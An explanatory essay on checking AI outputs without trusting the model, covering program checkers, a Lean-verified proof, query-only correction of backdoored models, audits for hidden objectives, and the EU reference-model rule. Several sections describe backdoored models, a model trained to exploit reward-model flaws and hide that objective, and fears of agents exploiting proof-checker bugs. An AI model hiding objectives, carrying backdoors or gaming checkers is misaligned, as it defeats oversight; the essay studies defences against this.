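For some tasks, a user can confirm an answer without trusting the system that produced it. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives a program and an input, and can also run the program on other inputs. It almost always accepts if the program is correct on every input, and almost always rejects if the program's answer to the given input is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

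Matrix multiplication has a simple check. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list v of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Bv) equals Cv, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, each test misses the error at most half the time, so the chance that twenty tests with fresh random lists all miss it is less than one in a million.

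A checker can also test a program's answer by running the program on follow-up problems. Suppose a program reports that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and has the program decide whether the result matches the first network. A correct program always gets this right. But if the two networks are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program can only guess, and its chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million.

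These checks replace trust in a complicated program with trust in a simple one. They need a precise definition of a right answer and a way to test for it that takes less work, or is easier to trust, than the method of finding it. Mathematical proof meets both requirements.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after confirming four things:

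1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem in the code is the one in Mathlib, as two independent tools confirmed.
4. Every step of the exported proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others.

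Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone could prove the hypothesis by adding it as an axiom. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

The checkers needed scrutiny because AI models had become good at finding bugs in them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that some people feared an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Running several checkers helps only if they do not share a bug, so Breitner had recently built con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, accepted the Riemann proof.

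The first and third checks can matter more than the fourth. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture by Lech that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise. A valid proof of the wrong statement still passes every proof checker. Tao's *Palomar* (2026), which announces a registry of Lean proofs, also lists a match in meaning between the formal and informal statements as something to check.

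People can accept the result without trusting Claude or understanding how it found the proof. For the same reason, the proof is not evidence about Claude's next answer, because a model with a hidden fault could produce the same 17 million correct lines.

### Correcting a model without finding the fault

Another approach keeps a suspect model in use and corrects its answers without locating its faults. It works for random self-reducible tasks, where one can compute the answer to any particular question from the answers to random questions.

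Take a function f that multiplies whole numbers by some fixed number and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Such a function is linear, so for every x and r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the right function is f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and a model computes it correctly except at x = 13, where someone has planted a wrong answer. A user who wants f(13) picks a random number, say 50, adds it to 13, and asks the model for f(63) and f(50). The model answers 37 and 47. Subtracting gives −10, which is 91 modulo 101. This equals 7 × 13, so the user gets the right answer without asking the model about 13.

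If r is equally likely to be any of the 101 remainders, so is x + r, even if an attacker chose x. Each of the two questions is therefore random, so if the model is wrong on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2q. If q is 1 per cent, one attempt fails at most 2 per cent of the time. The most common result of nine attempts, each with a new r, is wrong less than once in two million times.

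On a linear task, the correction therefore turns a guarantee about random inputs into something close to a guarantee about every input, including any an attacker picks. It also works on backdoors that no inspection could find, because it does not depend on detecting them.

The same method works for polynomials, with more questions. For any quadratic function,

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

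so three random-looking questions replace the original one, and the chance of error in one attempt is at most 3q.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They show how to remove or weaken backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "heavy" function, which is largely determined by a few simple wave-like patterns. Their methods only query the model. They rely on an assumption about the task rather than the model's internals, so an attacker who controls the model cannot make the assumption false.

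The assumption also limits the method. A user who knows that a task is linear could often fit the function directly from a modest number of reliable examples and discard the model. The correction is useful when such examples are scarce and the model is the only source of answers. Few tasks that people give to neural networks have such a simple structure. For example, nobody has an equation that recovers the right medical advice for one patient from the advice for random others. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions, common in real data, would also allow this kind of repair, and suggest that access to the model's weights might help.

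### Auditing with interpretability tools

If a task has no such structure and its answers are hard to check, an auditor can try to examine the model itself. Researchers test how well this works by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favour this. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

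Four teams investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three could examine its weights and training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and probing conversations. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Access therefore made a large difference, but the training data included documents that described the flaws, and such documents might not exist for a real hidden objective.

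Such exercises show how much a clean audit should count for. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the tools would find one 75 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.25 / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) = 2.7 per cent

This is useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof. The 75 per cent detection rate would also have to be measured on planted objectives, and one that arose during ordinary training might be harder to find. The rate would be practically zero against a cryptographic backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described in 2022.

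Reading two models' internal activity instead of their written answers does not make them more independent either. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes of this activity accepted fewer shared false claims than the written answers did (9.1 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent), but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated. The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors from the internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct claim that both models accepted, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of claim. On new datasets, this fell to about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

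In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor can use them to look for faults in a reference, but cannot yet rely on them to show that it has none.

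### Where can a chain of references stop?

Each of these methods requires trusting something else, such as a second compiler, a proof checker or an interpretability tool, which may in turn depend on another tool. For example, Wheeler found a proof about compilers with the program Prover9 and checked it with another program, Ivy, whose correctness had been proved in a third system, ACL2. Wheeler and colleagues then went through the proof by hand, which they could do because its main part has only 19 steps.

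A chain can therefore stop at something small enough for people to examine completely. The Guix project, which distributes free software, builds its compilers from a program of 357 bytes. The program's source writes out each byte as a pair of digits, with comments, so a reader can check the bytes against the source by hand. The program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds another, and so on up to a full C compiler. LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) reports that more than 22,000 packages depend on this 357-byte program.

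Even this chain needs a computer to run on. Thompson warned that sabotage in hardware would be harder still to detect. Wheeler's test could in principle apply to chips, but showing that two chips are identical is much harder than showing that two files are. Wheeler's page includes a 2016 example of a malicious change to a processor that could be as small as a single logic gate.

In mathematics, the chain behind a proof checker stops at axioms. Con-leche's guarantee depends on set theory, and by Gödel's theorem, if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians accept set theory because they find its axioms plausible and a century of heavy use has produced no contradiction.

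Nobody has built a large language model from parts that people can check one at a time, and a model's behaviour doesn't follow from any axioms. If the model's answers are proofs or programs with precise specifications, the chain can bypass the model and end at a checker. For most other uses, the chain ends at a record of tests and past performance, and someone has to decide how long that record must be.

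## What do regulators and developers accept as a safe reference?

When people cannot prove a model safe or check each of its answers, regulators must decide which test records are good enough and when a new model may rely on an older model's record. The European Union has a written rule for this. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread across society. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, that developers can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

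The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every developer to consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 lets a developer do less for a new model that closely resembles a safe older one.

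### The EU's reference-model rule

The developer first needs a "safe reference model", and a model can qualify for one risk without qualifying for another. It must meet three conditions:

1. Either the model went on the market before the Code's publication, or the developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.
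2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer may then treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
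2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

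This is certification by reduction with a loosely defined link. The older model's assessment supports the claim that R is safe, and the benchmarks and the list of known differences link L to R. Being similarly safe or safer frees a developer from several duties:

- It need not have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk before release.
- It need not give outside evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
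- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- It need not update that report every six months, a duty that otherwise applies to its most capable models, provided that the new model qualifies for every systemic risk identified.

The developer must still evaluate the model itself, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Even during those six months, a serious incident involving the reference can require the developer to update its report on the new model within a reasonable time. If the new model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model, withdraw it or otherwise make it safe before proceeding.

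### What the conditions leave unchecked

A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though it has not gone through the Code's full assessment. The developer only has to know enough about the model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the benchmark condition, a developer cannot use one of these older models as the reference for a new model that clearly outscores all of them, but can do so for a smaller or cheaper model. The other route requires the AI Office to have received the reference model's report, but not to have approved it.

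The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into any model it built. The developer knows the architecture, has the weights and can run any test it likes, while outsiders often lack this access. But the developer may still not understand how the model works, and another model that closely matches a poorly understood reference is likely to share the reference's undiscovered faults.

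Lightweight benchmarks are also a noisy way to compare two models. Suppose each model answers about 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, and their results are independent. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 2.5 percentage points

A developer that counts a rise as real only when it is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level will miss a true rise of three points nearly four times out of five. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error. One way to provide this margin is to require the developer to rule out a rise above some limit. The developer could rule out a rise of more than two points with 95 per cent confidence only if the new model scored at least 2.2 points below the reference on these questions.

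A lower score is also better evidence of what a model can do than of what it tends to do. A weaker model may follow harmful requests that a stronger one refuses. The third condition covers such differences only if someone knows about them or has reason to suspect them. Outside evaluators might have found these differences, but the exemption removes the duty to bring evaluators in.

### The case for the rule

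Developers release many versions of their models, and most are less capable than the best model they already sell. Fully assessing each one would use up scarce expertise. The Code suggests that an evaluation team usually needs at least 20 business days for one systemic risk and one method. It also requires outside evaluators to have deep knowledge of the risk and experience of testing models, and few people have both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* addresses how to judge their qualifications and independence, and the AI Office held a workshop on the same subject. Spending a month on a small variant of an old model leaves these evaluators less time for a new model with dangerous abilities.

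Samwald and colleagues therefore want scrutiny to match the risk and see no need to repeat assessments that still apply. Under the clauses on "other reasonable grounds", a developer cannot rely on benchmark scores when it has other evidence of danger. For example, if staff learned that the new model had been trained on the outputs of a model with a serious fault, good benchmark scores would not be enough.

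The rule is most convincing for a version that differs from a thoroughly assessed reference in one limited way, such as a quantized copy, because the developer knows what changed and can design tests for it. A separately trained model with similar scores is the weakest case, since it can differ from the reference in ways that nobody thought to test.

The Code also exempts a model from its rules on protection against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from stealing it. This argument doesn't assume that the public model is safe, because it concerns only the extra harm that the theft could cause.

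### What is known about its use

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework for the Code in August 2025, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. But as of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly named a safe reference model under Appendix 2 and shown how a new model meets the conditions. Developers may still be using the rule, because the justification goes in a report to the AI Office, and a developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to publish even a summary of that report.

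The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office can also run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The answers could matter for the reference rule, because an incident may give reasonable grounds to doubt a model that others rely on. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and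 call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, makes the related criticism that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Under Appendix 2, developers also choose the reference and the benchmarks, and judge which gains are minor.

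The AI Office has taken a stricter line on comparisons with a reference that nobody claims is safe. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may allow them to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

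### How developers compare their own models

Developers compare models publicly in their system cards, the reports they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) describes it as the company's most capable Sonnet model but adds that it "does not advance our capability frontier", because Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models are more capable. If a stronger model has not raised the risk of, say, a cyberattack to an unacceptable level, a weaker one seems unlikely to do so. Anthropic still evaluated Sonnet 5 in several areas of risk before release, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, rather than rely on this argument alone.

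The same card describes the model's alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts against people's intentions, as "very low" but "higher than for previous Sonnet models". This is less reassuring than the capability comparison with stronger models, so if a developer made these comparisons under Appendix 2, the outcome could depend on which reference it chose. A very capable reference makes the benchmark condition easy to meet. But if that reference's risks are acceptable only because of strong safeguards, a weaker model without them could still be more dangerous.

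Two products are most closely linked when they share the same weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but uses extra computing power in parallel when it answers. OpenAI ran its default safety evaluations on GPT-5.5 and generally treated the results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version. That is reasonable for many properties, but extra computing can make a model more capable. If one attempt at a dangerous task succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a system that makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a success will succeed about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Samwald and colleagues list increased computing at the time of use among the changes that can require a new report.

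Anthropic has also released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* for the two (1 September 2026) describes Fable as the version for general use, with added safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the safeguards only block answers, Mythos can give any harmful help that Fable can, so a finding that Mythos cannot do something dangerous also covers Fable. A similar finding about Fable would not cover Mythos, because tests of Fable may measure only how well its safeguards work. The Code accordingly requires comparisons under Appendix 2 to use a single version of each model.

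Earlier assessments are not enough when a model is clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" and the company's first to reach the Critical level in its own framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and an older model's record could not have shown whether the new safeguards were adequate.

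Outsiders mostly have to judge these claims from the documents. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers in Norway compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were. They did not evaluate the models.

### Reference systems on the railways

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses nuclear power, aviation and finance as benchmarks for AI developers' safety policies, because people may expect a similar level of assurance from them. Railways and medical devices are more directly comparable to Appendix 2, because regulators in both fields have long accepted safety arguments based on an existing system.

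EU Regulation 402/2013 governs how railways assess the risk of a significant change, such as a new signalling system. For each hazard, the company proposing the change can follow a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the new system with a reference system. The reference must meet four conditions:

1. Experience in use has shown that its safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today in the country where the change will happen.
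2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It operates under similar operational conditions.
4. It operates under similar environmental conditions.

Where the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, or deal with the difference by another method. An independent assessment body checks how the company applied the process.

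The first condition closes a gap in the AI Code. A signalling system that entered service before the current rules can serve as a reference for a new one only if it would also qualify for approval now. The last two conditions specify something like the domain D, so a system with a good record on quiet rural lines cannot serve as a reference for one on a busy underground line. Appendix 2 covers changes in use less directly, through its conditions on foreseeable risks and known differences between the models.

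Railways also benefit from stability, which a regulator cannot create simply by writing a rule. A signalling system does the same few things for decades, so its record is good evidence of how it will behave next year. A language model's record is weaker evidence, because people keep finding new uses for the model and its developer may replace it within months.

### Medical devices and their predicates

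In the United States, most medical devices that need a review before sale reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

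When Congress created this system in 1976, it let manufacturers use devices already on sale as predicates, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never reviewed most of them for safety. The AI Code treats models from before July 2025 in much the same way. The Institute of Medicine (2011) concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* that clearance generally establishes only that a device resembles its predicate, which may never have been shown to be safe or effective. The institute recommended replacing the clearance process.

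A device cleared by the FDA can become a predicate for the next, so a new product may be many steps away from anything researchers tested thoroughly. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of a hip implant that its maker had recalled because too many failed. That ancestry went back more than five decades and included designs manufacturers had abandoned.

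AI devices have predicate chains too. By July 2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, well over 90% of which had come through 510(k) clearance. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, examined the ancestry of those cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. For example, one device might measure an organ and the next might look for disease in the same kind of scan, and accuracy at the first task is little evidence of accuracy at the second.

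Muehlematter and colleagues found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is somewhat reassuring, but many of the devices were new, and an AI tool that misses a tumour leaves less obvious evidence than a broken implant. The FDA can also ask for performance data in addition to the comparison on paper, and often does for AI. The ancestry studies therefore show that a long chain adds little to whatever evidence the latest manufacturer provides, not that devices with long chains are unsafe.

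### How small steps add up

Even a sequence of honest comparisons can allow a large decline. Suppose a reference device makes a harmful error in 1 per cent of cases, and the rule lets each new device be at most 2 per cent worse than the one before. The second device may have an error rate of 1.02 per cent, the third 1.0404 per cent, and so on. After ten steps, the rate may have reached

1 per cent × 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 per cent

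which is about 22 per cent worse than the original. After 35 steps it may have doubled. This is the most that the rule allows, and the actual rate could fall if some devices are better than their predecessors. But the rule would not prevent the full decline, and every device along the way would have passed.

Testing each device only against its predecessor also makes the decline hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1.00 to 1.02 per cent at the usual significance level, a tester would need about 3.9 million cases for each device. Detecting a rise from 1.00 to 1.22 per cent takes about 36,000 cases for each. Comparing the latest device with the original therefore takes far fewer cases than detecting every step. A rule that also limits the total decline from the original to 2 per cent stops the drift.

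Congress has adopted a version of this remedy for devices that change after clearance. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to agree on a plan with the FDA for future changes, such as retraining an AI model on new data, and then make them without a new clearance each time. But only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved can serve as a predicate for another manufacturer's device.

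The AI Code is less explicit. A model that qualifies as similarly safe has skipped parts of the full assessment, which suggests that it cannot become a safe reference model itself. On this reading, every comparison goes back to a model that either had a full assessment or predates the Code, and chains cannot form. But a developer could argue that its model completed every part of the assessment from which it was not exempt, and so qualifies as the next reference. Samwald and colleagues do not explicitly rule this out. The difference between the two readings could be large for a developer that releases a new version every few weeks and treats each minor gain as negligible.

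Risk ratings expressed in words could hide the same kind of drift. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk "very low" although it was higher than for earlier Sonnet models, and successive models could keep that rating while the risk rose with each. Ratings that are close together are also easy to misreport. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). To detect gradual change, a regulator would need the underlying measurements and some tests that stay the same from one model to the next.
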